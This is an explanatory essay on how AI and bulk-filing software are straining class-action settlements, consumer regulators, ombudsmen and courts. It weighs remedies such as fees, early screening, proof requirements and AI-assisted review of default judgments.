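People now use software to file claims in bulk through online forms that ask for no proof. The Ontario Bar Association says that nobody used to bother faking a $5 claim, but a program can submit tens of thousands. According to Mondaq, Digital Disbursements, a company that pays out settlements, counted about 422,000 suspected false claims in 2021 and more than 80 million in 2023, when it received some 135 million claims in total. Its caseload quadrupled over those two years, which explains only a small part of the rise. The company has an interest in the problem, and some of the suspected claims may be genuine.

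A recent settlement with Evenflo, which makes children's car seats, suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. Its administrator received 697,945 online claims from people it hadn't sent a notice to, and rejected 657,513 of them (94%) as probable fraud. After all the checks, 75,785 valid claims remained in February 2026, according to Open Class Actions' *Evenflo Settlement Payments*. The same group sent in only 622 paper forms, which need a stamp that costs little but still far more than filing a fake claim online.

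If a settlement divides a fixed fund among everyone who claims, false claims directly reduce what victims receive. In the $30 example, 900 honest customers could share $200,000. If 9,000 false claims were also accepted, the honest customers would receive about $18,000 between them. If the company instead pays a set amount per claim, it bears the loss and will probably offer less next time.

Nobody knows how much fraudsters receive. Steve Weisbrot, who runs the administrator Angeion, told Reuters that it was reasonable to think they had taken millions of dollars in recent years (Carrier Management, 2024). That is little money for the number of attempts, so the checks seem to stop most of them.

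Fraud checks can also reject honest people. Evenflo's administrator turned down online claims that showed three or more signs of fraud. If 2% of those claims were genuine, it wrongly refused about 13,000 people. It approved 40,432 online claims from the same group. Asking for receipts would stop more fake claims but, as the consumer bureau's figures show, would also deter most honest claimants. Sending payments to known customers avoids both problems.

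Software may also help real victims to claim. Some apps search a user's email or bank records for settlements the user could join, in exchange for a share of any payment. Kroll's *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* treats these apps as a middle category between bots and the established firms that file in bulk for real clients. Because some bulk filers represent real claimants, an administrator can't simply block everyone who sends thousands of claims from one source.

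### Europe and Britain

EU countries rely on approved organisations to bring joint claims, instead of private lawyers who look for a client. Under a 2020 directive that took effect in June 2023, consumer groups and public bodies that each country designates can sue a company on behalf of consumers. Each country decides whether its own consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people living in another EU country always have to opt in. The losing side normally pays the costs.

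Opting in creates the same problem as a claim form. If 9% of the 10,000 customers joined, the total claim would be about $27,000 instead of $300,000, and the case might not be worth bringing. Designated organisations are less likely to sue just to collect a settlement fee, but most have small budgets and can take only a few cases.

The United Kingdom has allowed opt-out class actions since 2015, but only for breaches of competition law. A claim that about 44 million people had overpaid because of Mastercard's fees was valued at around £14 billion but settled for £200 million, or less than £5 a person. In another case, a train company agreed to pay up to £25 million to passengers who had overpaid for tickets, but they claimed only about £216,000.

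Privacy claims are harder to combine. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. It held that each user would have to prove what Google had done with their data and what harm it had caused them.

Britain's loser-pays rule works better in class actions than in a $1,500 dispute. The class representative can't afford to pay the defendant's lawyers if the case fails, so an outside investor usually funds the case and takes on that risk in return for a share of any winnings. Because the investor has money to lose, it tends to avoid weak claims, unlike a judgment-proof plaintiff using a chatbot. But it also wants a large return, which leaves less for the class.

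### Pooling a defence

People sued in bulk by the same plaintiff often have different defences, because the errors in debt suits vary from one debtor to the next. Rule 23 allows a class of defendants, but courts rarely certify one, partly because few defendants would volunteer to represent the rest.

Debtors have done better by suing the collector together over how it runs its cases. In *Sykes v. Mel S. Harris*, New Yorkers alleged that a debt buyer, its law firm and a process server had won default judgments through false claims of delivery and sworn statements by people who knew nothing about the debts. The courts certified the class because the question of how the defendants produced these papers was common to all the cases, although each person's debt was an individual question. The defendants agreed to pay $59 million and to have well over 100,000 judgments cancelled. Individual defences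 could not have achieved this, especially for people who didn't know they had been sued.

Under the federal debt collection law, a class action can win no more than $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is lower, without proof of loss. In a class of 10,000, that is at most $50 each, compared with up to $1,000 for someone who sues alone. A collector may also point to an arbitration clause in the original credit agreement, though some courts hold that the collector gives up that right by suing first.

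Small businesses that receive the same AI-drafted demand could share a lawyer without forming a class. Suppose the 40 or so plumbing and heating companies near Sacramento that a solo lawyer targeted had together paid $6,000 for a brief on the legal question they shared. Each would have spent about $150 instead of $1,500. But they would first have had to find one another, since each received its own letter and nobody publishes a list of recipients. The sender could also drop any company that organised and write to 40 others.

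## Can public agencies do what individual lawsuits cannot?

An agency that takes complaints from the public can build the kind of list that the plumbing and heating companies near Sacramento lacked. If 500 people report the same fee at the same company, the agency can recognise a practice where each person saw only an odd charge on a bill. It can then demand the company's records and order it to stop, even if no victim has enough at stake to sue. The lawyers in the $30 class action needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. An agency pays its lawyers a salary whether they win or lose, so the main limit is how few cases they have time for.

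### A £3 booking fee

From April to December 2025, two British driving schools that belong to the AA, a motoring company, left a mandatory £3 booking fee out of their initial online prices and showed it to new customers only at the checkout. Regulators call this drip pricing, and British law bans it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, opened an investigation in November 2025. In April 2026 it fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered it to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 customers. The CMA puts the average refund at around £9.

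Nobody would sue over £9, since the court fee would be larger than the claim. A class action might have reached few of the learners, because at the 9% claim rate typical of American settlements, only about 7,200 would have asked for their money. Instead, the AA has to refund the card each customer used or post a cheque, without customers having to do anything. The order came about five months after the investigation began.

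The fine also changes the company's incentives. A health insurer that loses an appeal pays only what it already owed, but the AA had to pay almost £5 million after collecting roughly £760,000. The fee therefore made financial sense only if the chance of getting caught was below about 15%. Without the 40% discount for admitting the breach and settling early, the threshold would have been about 10%.

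Most companies probably face a much smaller chance than that. A British government study in 2023 found that 46% of online businesses used hidden or dripped fees, costing consumers between £595 million and £3.5 billion a year. In the first year of its new powers, the CMA investigated 14 businesses, sent 157 advisory and warning letters and secured £760,000 in refunds from the AA, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). Those refunds equal about a thousandth of the lowest estimate of the yearly cost. The estimate predates the new law and includes fees for which the CMA could not have secured refunds, but these differences hardly matter given the size of the gap.

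Software may help agencies catch more companies that break the law. The CMA uses AI agents that go through a website as a customer would and record what they find. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) reports that this work led to the investigations of the ticket marketplace StubHub and the retailer Marks Electrical. StubHub paid a fine of £889,200 and has to refund more than 50,000 customers about £10 per transaction. Marks Electrical paid £720,000 for adding extra services to customers' orders without asking them. An agency that works this way doesn't have to wait for complaints, which helps when each person loses too little to bother complaining.

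The CMA can also fine a company that won't hand over information. It fined Euro Car Parks, a parking operator, £473,000 for ignoring a formal request for three months. The company said several of its officers had mistaken the CMA's messages for a scam and blocked the CMA's email addresses. A motorist who wrote to the same company could not have forced it to answer without suing.

### Refunds after AMG Capital

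Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine a company and order refunds without going to court, as White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* explains. Fines can reach 10% of the company's worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is more. The company can appeal, but it must start the court case itself.

In the United States, the FTC usually needs a judge to make a company pay, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made this harder. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker, whose companies misled people about the cost of short-term loans, and a trial court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had relied on a section of its founding law that lets it ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. In *AMG Capital v. FTC*, nine years after the suit began, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this section doesn't let courts order refunds.

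The FTC can still win refunds quickly from a company that has broken one of its formal rules or certain statutes. Otherwise it first has to win a case before its own administrative judges, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Impersonating officials was already illegal before the FTC's 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, but the rule matters because it lets the agency go straight to court for the victims' money. If a new kind of automated fraud isn't covered by a rule, the FTC would have to take the longer route, and the money may be gone by then.

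The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has stronger powers in its own field. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to supervise banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting companies, and it can win refunds and penalties when they break federal consumer finance law. Senate Democrats say it has returned $21 billion directly to consumers, according to EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026). Since early 2025, however, it has rarely used these powers.

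### The consumer bureau's withdrawal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has dismissed or withdrawn from 57% of its enforcement cases and closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The bureau used to start between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year. Since adopting its new priorities, it has started one, against Synapse Financial Technologies, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026).

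The bureau has also undone finished cases. The CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback* lists 19 lawsuits that it dropped or withdrew from and 22 matters in which it ended or changed an existing order or promised to take no action. Eric Halperin, who ran enforcement there until he resigned in February 2025, says that in its previous 14 years the bureau had dropped one pending case and had never ended a settlement. In MortgagePoint's *CFPB Cuts Leave States and Courts Bracing for Fallout*, he estimates that about $360 million is lost or at risk from the undone settlements alone. Halperin is a critic of the new leadership, but the bureau's own list confirms the scale of the change.

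The administration's stated reasons are to reduce the burden on companies, stay within the limits Congress set, and avoid repeating the work of states and other federal agencies. The bureau says it will focus on military families and on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, instead of cases based on the view that consumers made "wrong" choices. Its acting director, Russell Vought, says he is reversing earlier "overreach". The Federal Reserve's inspector general has since found that under the previous director the bureau brought cases no more often than the averages it was compared with, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). That weakens the complaint that the bureau brought too many cases, but it doesn't show whether particular cases stretched the law.

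At least one of the dropped cases looks much like the one against the AA. The bureau had sued SoLo Funds, a lending app, alleging that it advertised loans at no cost but designed its screens so that almost every borrower paid a fee. The bureau dismissed the suit on 21 February 2025, nine months after filing it, according to the *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo* (2025) by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers. The borrowers and the fees were identifiable, so the case seems to meet the new criteria unless the bureau regards paying the fee as the borrower's choice. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

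The argument about repeating states' work fits some of the other cases better. In January 2023, the bureau and New York's attorney general jointly sued Credit Acceptance, a car lender, alleging that it hid the cost of its loans. The bureau withdrew in April 2025, and New York is continuing alone, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Dismisses Two Actions Against Student Loan Trusts and Subprime Auto Lender*. Seven state attorneys general were already suing the company Stratfs alongside the bureau, according to Goodwin's *CFPB is proceeding with some of its enforcement actions* (2025). The bureau planned to continue that case.

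States and private lawyers have revived some of the 22 lawsuits that the bureau had dismissed by August 2025, including one against Capital One, according to WTOP's *Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025). But a state mainly protects its own residents, and a bank that misleads customers in 50 states may face a case in only one or two. The bureau has also withdrawn from joint examinations and joint enforcement work with states. The GAO adds that the bureau plans to supervise companies less where states have "ample authority" but has not specified which companies or states.

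It is hard to show how much consumers have lost. The Guardian found that complaints against companies whose cases the bureau abandoned rose by more than 75% on average, and that 17 of 23 named defendants had more complaints than before. EconoTimes's summary of the analysis warns that this is only a correlation. The Guardian also counted 2.7 million published complaints against all companies in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2026 by November, a rise of 133%. Complaints against the abandoned defendants therefore grew more slowly than complaints in general, which makes the 75% figure weak evidence on its own. A fair test would compare the defendants with similar lenders, because most complaints concern credit reporting.

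The bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026. It has proposed to cut 67% of its posts, which would leave about 570, but a lawsuit has held up the plan. Political changes could reverse the cuts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee next year, wants a law that would automatically fund the bureau in full. President Trump's nominee to run the bureau is a former Capital One executive. The protection people get from an agency therefore depends partly on elections.

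### Six million complaints

The same agency has received far more complaints while its staff shrank. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1,657,600 in 2023 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The rise has continued in 2026, with the bureau sending companies almost 5.4 million complaints in the first nine months, about as many as the GAO counted for all of 2025.

Complaining to the bureau is free and can be an effective remedy. The bureau forwards the complaint to the company, usually within a day, and the company has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer. In 2025 companies answered 99.6% of complaints on time. They gave some customers money back, including 12% of those who complained about credit cards, and corrected a record or fixed some other problem in 37% of all cases. Someone with a wrong entry on her credit report can get it removed this way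 without a lawyer or a hearing.

About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports. The CFPB attributes the rise in complaints to several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms that file for paying customers, influencers who encourage their followers to complain, and AI tools that can act for an individual. It doesn't say how much each contributed. FedScoop suggests credit repair firms may be the biggest factor. But complaints about everything else also rose, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to over 800,000 in 2025, and credit repair firms are a much weaker explanation for that increase.

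The evidence that many of the complaints are false is mixed. Companies returned about 470,000 in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit reporting company accounted for more than 90% of these. Either fraudsters favoured that company or it labelled complaints as suspected fraud far more freely than its rivals did. The three big credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 by changing or deleting something, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

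The bureau describes these as corrections of inaccurate entries, and many must be. Some could be the equivalent of a nuisance settlement. If an employee needs 20 minutes to check whether an old debt is real and ten seconds to delete it, a company with millions of complaints will be tempted to delete. A borrower with an accurate bad record would then benefit from complaining repeatedly, and lenders would learn less about everyone. Checking a sample of the deletions could show how often this happens, but nobody has published such a check.

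### Agentic flooding

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied whether this is happening elsewhere. They define agentic flooding as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public body. They used language models to search for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and courts, and the models named 2,288 services that might be affected.

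To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. A person reviewed each case before it went into the final list, which has 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

The cases come from very different systems. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 largely to AI, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The surges mostly involve ordinary chatbots. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Longer or more complicated requests were more common (76 cases) than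 an increase in the number of requests (50).

Schmitz and colleagues accept that their method can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. They searched only for surges, and just 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time. In some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT. They argue that any explanation other than AI would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, and an overloaded office has a reason to blame chatbots instead of its own delays or budget. On the other hand, the study must have missed many real cases, because it counted only those that somebody publicly blamed on AI.

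Complaints to two of Britain's ombudsmen, who investigate free of charge, have risen sharply, but it is hard to tell why. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) accepted 2,253 cases about social landlords in 2020–21 and more than 13,000 in 2025–26, and it expects a further 60% rise in 2026–27. Its announcement of these figures doesn't mention AI. Landlords had to adopt a formal complaints code in the same years, which may have led more tenants to complain. Complaints to the ombudsman for English local councils rose 33% in 2025–26, to 27,625, the steepest increase in a decade, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman*.

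### Fees, barriers and other answers

Schmitz and colleagues think governments can stop most surges, and they don't expect public services to collapse. They think governments will probably choose the fastest measures, such as fees, limits on how often a person may apply, or compulsory appointments. Governments had already added such barriers in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. These measures need little preparation, whereas redesigning a service can take years. But they are most likely to deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers, and they may do little to stop a determined abuser.

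The consumer bureau has taken similar steps. Since February 2026, people have had to click through warnings before they complain to the bureau, and they must first dispute any credit report error with the credit reporting company. The bureau also checks the email address and phone number of anyone who opens an account. In *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center objects to the "onerous and legally dubious statements" that people have to accept about their eligibility.

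The identity check seems the better of these measures. It takes an honest person a minute, while someone who files thousands of complaints under borrowed names needs a working phone number for each. A warning may make an anxious first-time complainant wonder whether she is allowed to continue, while a program will tick the box and proceed.

The Housing Ombudsman is adding almost 80 caseworkers and has promised to finish 80% of cases within 12 months. To pay for this, it is raising the annual fee it charges landlords from £8.03 to £9.64 a home, so tenants can still complain for free. Landlords eventually pass costs on, but the increase is £1.61 a home per year. The Property Ombudsman, which covers estate and letting agents, has refused to make people declare whether AI wrote their complaint, and it uses AI itself to handle the volume. Its head told The Negotiator that legitimate complaints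 should not face "unnecessary barriers" (*Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*).

Even with more caseworkers and faster software, an ombudsman still decides cases one at a time, so its costs rise with every complaint. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* proposes that public bodies look for ways to let one person's complaint solve the problem for others. The British civic technology charity's own freedom of information website, for example, publishes the answers to requests so that the next person doesn't have to ask. mySociety suggests that ombudsmen should likewise do more to fix the cause of a complaint for everyone affected. In the AA case, all 80,000 customers received refunds, and neither that result nor the CMA's workload would have depended on whether ten customers complained about the £3 fee or 10,000 did so with AI's help.

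This approach doesn't suit every dispute. Whether a landlord repaired one family's boiler in time depends on the facts of that home, so one order cannot decide 13,000 such cases. The approach also requires somebody to look for patterns in the complaints. In the summer of 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing people's own descriptions of what had happened to them, arguing that the benefit was "minimal" and that the data often misled readers. The GAO's December report found the bureau's complaint data reliable enough to describe trends. Because the bureau has fewer staff to read the descriptions, state attorneys general, journalists and class action lawyers would have been the most likely to notice that thousands of people were describing the same fee.

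## Can courts screen out cheap claims without shutting out good ones?

Until recently, the effort of writing a complaint kept many claims out of court. It was a crude filter because it depended on a person's time and money and only loosely on whether she was in the right. A company with a weak claim could pay a lawyer, while a tenant with a good claim often could not. The same friction also held back some companies. According to Arbel, it deters debt buyers from suing over less than $500, and often less than $1,000. AI has removed much of the friction for everyone, so courts now have to decide what should replace it.

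### Filing fees and waivers

In theory, a fee that only winners get back should separate good claims from bad ones fairly well. In the $1,500 dispute, with $20 of AI drafting and a $145 fee, the claim with a 10% chance of winning would lose money on average, while the claim with a 90% chance would still be worth about $1,315.

But someone with a good claim has to pay the $145 first, and a tenant whose landlord has just kept her deposit may not have it. Arbel calls court fees regressive and notes that even small obstacles matter. Poor people are less likely to take part in a case if they live farther from the courthouse, even when they could lose their homes.

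A flat fee also barely affects weak claims for large sums. A federal suit with a 10% chance of winning is worth the $411 fee if the plaintiff seeks more than about $3,900, and self-represented employees now often demand hundreds of thousands. A $145 fee also does not stop a plaintiff who expects the defendant to pay $600 to end the case.

Courts waive the fee for people who can show that they are poor. This lets in their good claims but also their weak ones, and it doesn't help people who earn slightly too much to qualify. Cutting fees for everyone would hurt some defendants. If California charged $30 instead of $225 for an ordinary suit, a debt buyer suing over $500 accounts would need to collect only 10% of what it claims to break even, down from 49%. A fee that rose with the number of suits a plaintiff files each year would address both problems better, although a bulk filer might split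 its cases among several companies.

### Reading complaints before the defendant has to answer

When a federal court waives a plaintiff's fee, it must dismiss the case if the complaint is frivolous or states no valid claim. Judges usually check this before the defendant receives the papers, so she may never spend anything. This early review is one of the few filters that help the defendant as well as the court.

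However, the requirement doesn't cover most of the recent growth. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, people who paid the fee filed about three-quarters of the extra federal suits by plaintiffs without lawyers. A judge can dismiss a frivolous complaint from someone who has paid, but doesn't have to check for one. Reviewing all 41,490 pro se cases that federal courts received in fiscal 2025 would take about 11 full-time lawyers if each complaint took half an hour. The half hour is a guess, and long AI-drafted complaints could easily take several times that, but the cost looks small next to what defendants would save.

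The bigger worry is that early review stops people who have a good claim but describe it badly. In decisions in 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court began to require complaints to state facts that make the claim plausible, partly to spare defendants the cost of discovery. Arbel cites evidence that the change had little effect except on self-represented plaintiffs, who now face more dismissals.

In 1996, Congress imposed strict screening on prisoners' lawsuits through the Prison Litigation Reform Act. Prisoners must use the prison's own complaint procedure before they sue, and judges review their complaints at the start of the case. Prisoners' filings fell by about 40% in the five years after the Act passed. But the legal scholar Margo Schlanger, in *Inmate Litigation* (2003), concluded that the Act had also made sound constitutional claims harder to bring and to win.

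Judges do some early review in conversation. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a plaintiff who slipped and fell in a store and demanded $700,000. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, explained why it was wrong and suggested a lower one. A plaintiff may believe this more readily from a judge than from the store's lawyer. But these conversations take up the judge's time, and the store has usually hired its lawyer by then.

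### Orders against repeat filers

Courts can also restrict one person's filings. In the case of Donald Sauve, who sued his ex-wife, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of the federal court in Minnesota ordered that any further papers would be "shredded without any additional notice" (TechSpot).

An order like this stops someone who has already shown what he will do, so it puts few honest people at risk. But it comes only after the people he sued have been through the case. Judges more often require a repeat filer to get permission before he files again, which still lets him bring a sound claim, while the shredding order, taken literally, would block even that.

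Permission requirements don't always work. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, a 2025 case in the same Minnesota court, the judge noted that two earlier restrictions on the plaintiff had "proven inadequate" to stop his misconduct. An order also normally covers only the court that issued it, as did the one against Vivek Shah over his privacy claims. Cohen-Sasson found that most people who use AI to sue are not serial litigants, so restricting repeat filers would not affect most of the new cases.

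### Longer papers and clearer ones

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a man without a lawyer said he had prepared his submissions with AI. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who file irrelevant AI-generated arguments, and won't always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. She also described a trend towards long, aggressive and incomprehensible court papers, and suspected AI was behind at least some of them. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer quoted in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026), agrees that AI may be adding to delays but also blames a shortage of judges.

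Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has had a better experience. She told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than motions people write themselves, because she can usually tell what the writer is arguing. She still has to look out for invented cases. Self-represented people also answer her questions more confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot.

Both judges could be right. AI helps people express valid points they couldn't put into words themselves, but it also makes it easier to fill 40 pages without a valid point. Canadian judges say in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) that filings have become cleaner but also more voluminous, and need more checking.

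A court's total work can grow even if each case becomes easier. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that Braswell's court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, partly because of immigration petitions and partly because of AI-assisted suits. If each case took a third less time and the number of cases doubled, the total work would still rise by a third.

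Page limits make filings shorter without making them less clear. They used to be hard on people without lawyers, who often can't tell which facts matter. A chatbot can now cut 40 pages to ten in seconds, though it may cut the wrong facts. But page limits don't reduce the number of filings. Even if Graciela Dela Torre's 22 motions against Nippon Life had each been short, the insurer's lawyers would still have had to read them all. Courts would also need to limit how many motions a party can file without permission.

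### Disclosing AI use

Many judges now require people to disclose AI use or vouch for its output. In March 2025 Kai Scott, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers and self-represented people to disclose generative AI use and certify that their citations are accurate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A New York court told parties who had used AI to sign a certificate that they had checked the filing or have it struck (Ropes & Gray). The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes everyone fully responsible for their filings, whether or not they used AI.

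The certificate may remind a first-time litigant to look up the cases her chatbot cited, so the other side's lawyer doesn't have to. Disclosing AI use does much less on its own. It doesn't show whether a claim is sound, and judges can't easily catch someone who lies about it, since AI detectors give very different answers about the same complaint. People who admit using AI may therefore face more suspicion than those who hide it.

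### Proof before a default judgment

These filters would do little to stop a debt buyer. It pays its fees, its lawyers write short complaints without invented cases, and judges have no reason to call it vexatious. The person it sues usually doesn't answer, so the court has to check the claim itself to protect her.

Many states now require debt buyers to file some proof. As of December 2023, 27 jurisdictions required certain plaintiffs to give the court specific information about the debt (LawAtlas (2024)). According to NCAJ, Alaska, Maine, New York, Wisconsin, Washington State and Washington, D.C. go further and require every creditor to prove that it served the defendant and that the debt is valid, and to show how it calculated the amount, before it can get a default judgment. In 2026 Virginia and Washington passed laws that also require courts to confirm that the documents are accurate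 (Pew Charitable Trusts).

California's version, which took effect in 2014, covers debt buyers but not original creditors. The buyer must attach a document showing that the customer agreed to the debt, and state the balance, the date of the last payment and everyone who has owned the debt. Before a default judgment, the buyer must add business records and a sworn statement, and a judge decides instead of a clerk.

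*More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.6 million cases from 16 counties to compare debt buyers with original creditors, who were exempt from the law, and measures how the gap between them changed after it took effect. *More Paper in Connecticut* (2024), by the same team, does this for a 2014 change to the rules of that state's main trial court. The table shows the change for debt buyers relative to original creditors.

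| Outcome | California | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suits filed | No significant change | About 10 fewer a quarter |
| Defendants who respond | No significant change | No significant change |
| Default judgments | Down 7 percentage points (average 49%) | No significant change |
| Time to judgment | 10 weeks longer (average 42) | No significant change |
| Orders to seize money or property | Not reported here | Down 15 percentage points (average 33%) |

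The seven-point fall in California is a gain for defendants who did nothing. Defendants didn't start responding, so the fall probably came from judges who refused judgments and buyers who couldn't produce the records. Part of it may only be delay, since 13% of the cases were still open when the data ended. The law doesn't seem to have put buyers off suing. Either the records cost them little, or they expected courts not to check.

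There is good evidence for the second explanation. A 2020 study by the Center for Responsible Lending found that debt buyers filed 61% of a sample of California suits without the minimum documents, and that judges granted nearly a quarter of the default judgments without them (cited in Aneja and colleagues). Aneja and colleagues also read 88 randomly chosen debt buyers' suits from 2021 and 2022 in Connecticut's small claims courts. None met all the requirements and only one included the contract, but most of the buyers still won by default. Aneja and colleagues suggest that judges check the documents again when a creditor asks to seize the debtor's money, which would catch some errors before the defendant loses any money.

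### The Los Angeles project

The Los Angeles Superior Court handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. Its staff lawyers have about four minutes for each, and the file averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an audit, by a Stanford team working with the court, of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers. The court should have refused 4% outright, for example because the debt was too old, and reduced the amount in 10%. It should have required corrections first in 32%, although these categories may overlap. If the 4% rate held across all 30,000 requests, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. Some defendants in those cases may still have owed money, and even a complete file can name the wrong person.

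The team then built a program called the Default Assistant. It converts the scanned papers to text and finds the pages that relate to each legal requirement, and a language model copies the relevant passages. The program discards any passage that doesn't match the original file. The model then recommends whether the papers satisfy the requirement, with links to the pages, and a person decides.

To test the program, the team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

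Pew Charitable Trusts reports that AI-supported review cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. The first figure covers only errors about the balance of the debt, and the second only the time spent checking whether the debt was too old. Both come from an earlier version of Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, and are its best statistically significant results on single requirements. In the July 2026 version, students using the program were 25.9% faster on average, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points from about 88%, which means roughly 45% fewer errors.

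The averages hide a large difference between kinds of defect.

| What the court should do | Reviews of such cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases wrongly flagged, without and with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 18%, 9% |
| Reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 7%, 9% |
| Require corrections | 44 | 38 | 39 | 31%, 18% |

The program helped students catch inflated amounts, but they found only one more of the cases the court should have refused. Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which helps honest creditors. There were too few defective cases to conclude much more.

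The court might benefit more from the program than the students did. It had granted every request in a random sample of 92, including six it should have refused. Students without AI caught most such cases, though they had a checklist and more than twice as much time. But the court might benefit less because its staff know the work better, and because people who use a program for months may stop checking it. Even in one afternoon, some students accepted wrong recommendations, though they caught most of them. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the program permanently, and Stanford researchers also plan to test AI error checks in its eviction cases.

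### More capacity or narrower rights

Arbel argues that courts should build many more tools of this kind because the usual response to a surge in cases is worse. Judges and lawmakers tend to raise fees, demand more detail in complaints or ask for evidence earlier, which he compares to adjusting a thermostat to keep the caseload steady. These changes also shrink people's rights, so someone who finally gets to court with AI's help could find that the law now gives her less. Arbel also considers waiting, banning or labelling AI filings, and hiring far more judges, but he prefers to use AI inside the courts. He doesn't think the tools have to be perfect, since overloaded judges also make mistakes. He cites research that judges spend more effort on each case when they have fewer, and that appeal judges examined civil cases less closely when other appeals surged.

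The argument is strong for default judgments, where the realistic alternative is a four-minute check. It is weaker for contested cases, because a court that decides twice as fast doesn't lower the defendant's bill unless it dismisses the weak claim before she has to answer it.

After a Quebec judge issued a ruling that cited fake cases, the province's courts adopted joint guidelines on judges' use of AI. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that judges may use AI to polish or translate their own text and to find information in a fixed set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, weigh evidence or draft reasons. Under these guidelines, the Default Assistant could probably find the date of the last payment but not advise on whether the debt is too old.

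The usual objection is that a losing party has a right to a decision by a judge who can explain it, and nobody can fully explain a language model's output. That objection is weaker when a program points to a page that a person can read in seconds. A writer in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, supports AI checks of default requests if the court can see what the program reviewed and why it did or didn't flag a problem. But a defendant who never appears can't complain about a problem the program missed. The Stanford team also concedes that courts may become reluctant to change rules they have built into software.

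Other tools are harder to assess. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000 with Learned Hand, which makes an AI clerk, and Riverside County uses the program mainly to draft research memos for judges. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results (Pulitzer Center). Some California judges worry about errors and leaks of their data, according to the Daily Journal.

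### British Columbia's online tribunal

A court can also make disputes cheaper to resolve. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, decides small claims of up to C$5,000 and many disputes between condominium owners. People file online and try to negotiate, and a case manager helps them settle. If they can't, a tribunal member usually decides from their written submissions, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order.

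Hardly any lawyer would have taken Jake Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including C$125 in tribunal fees.

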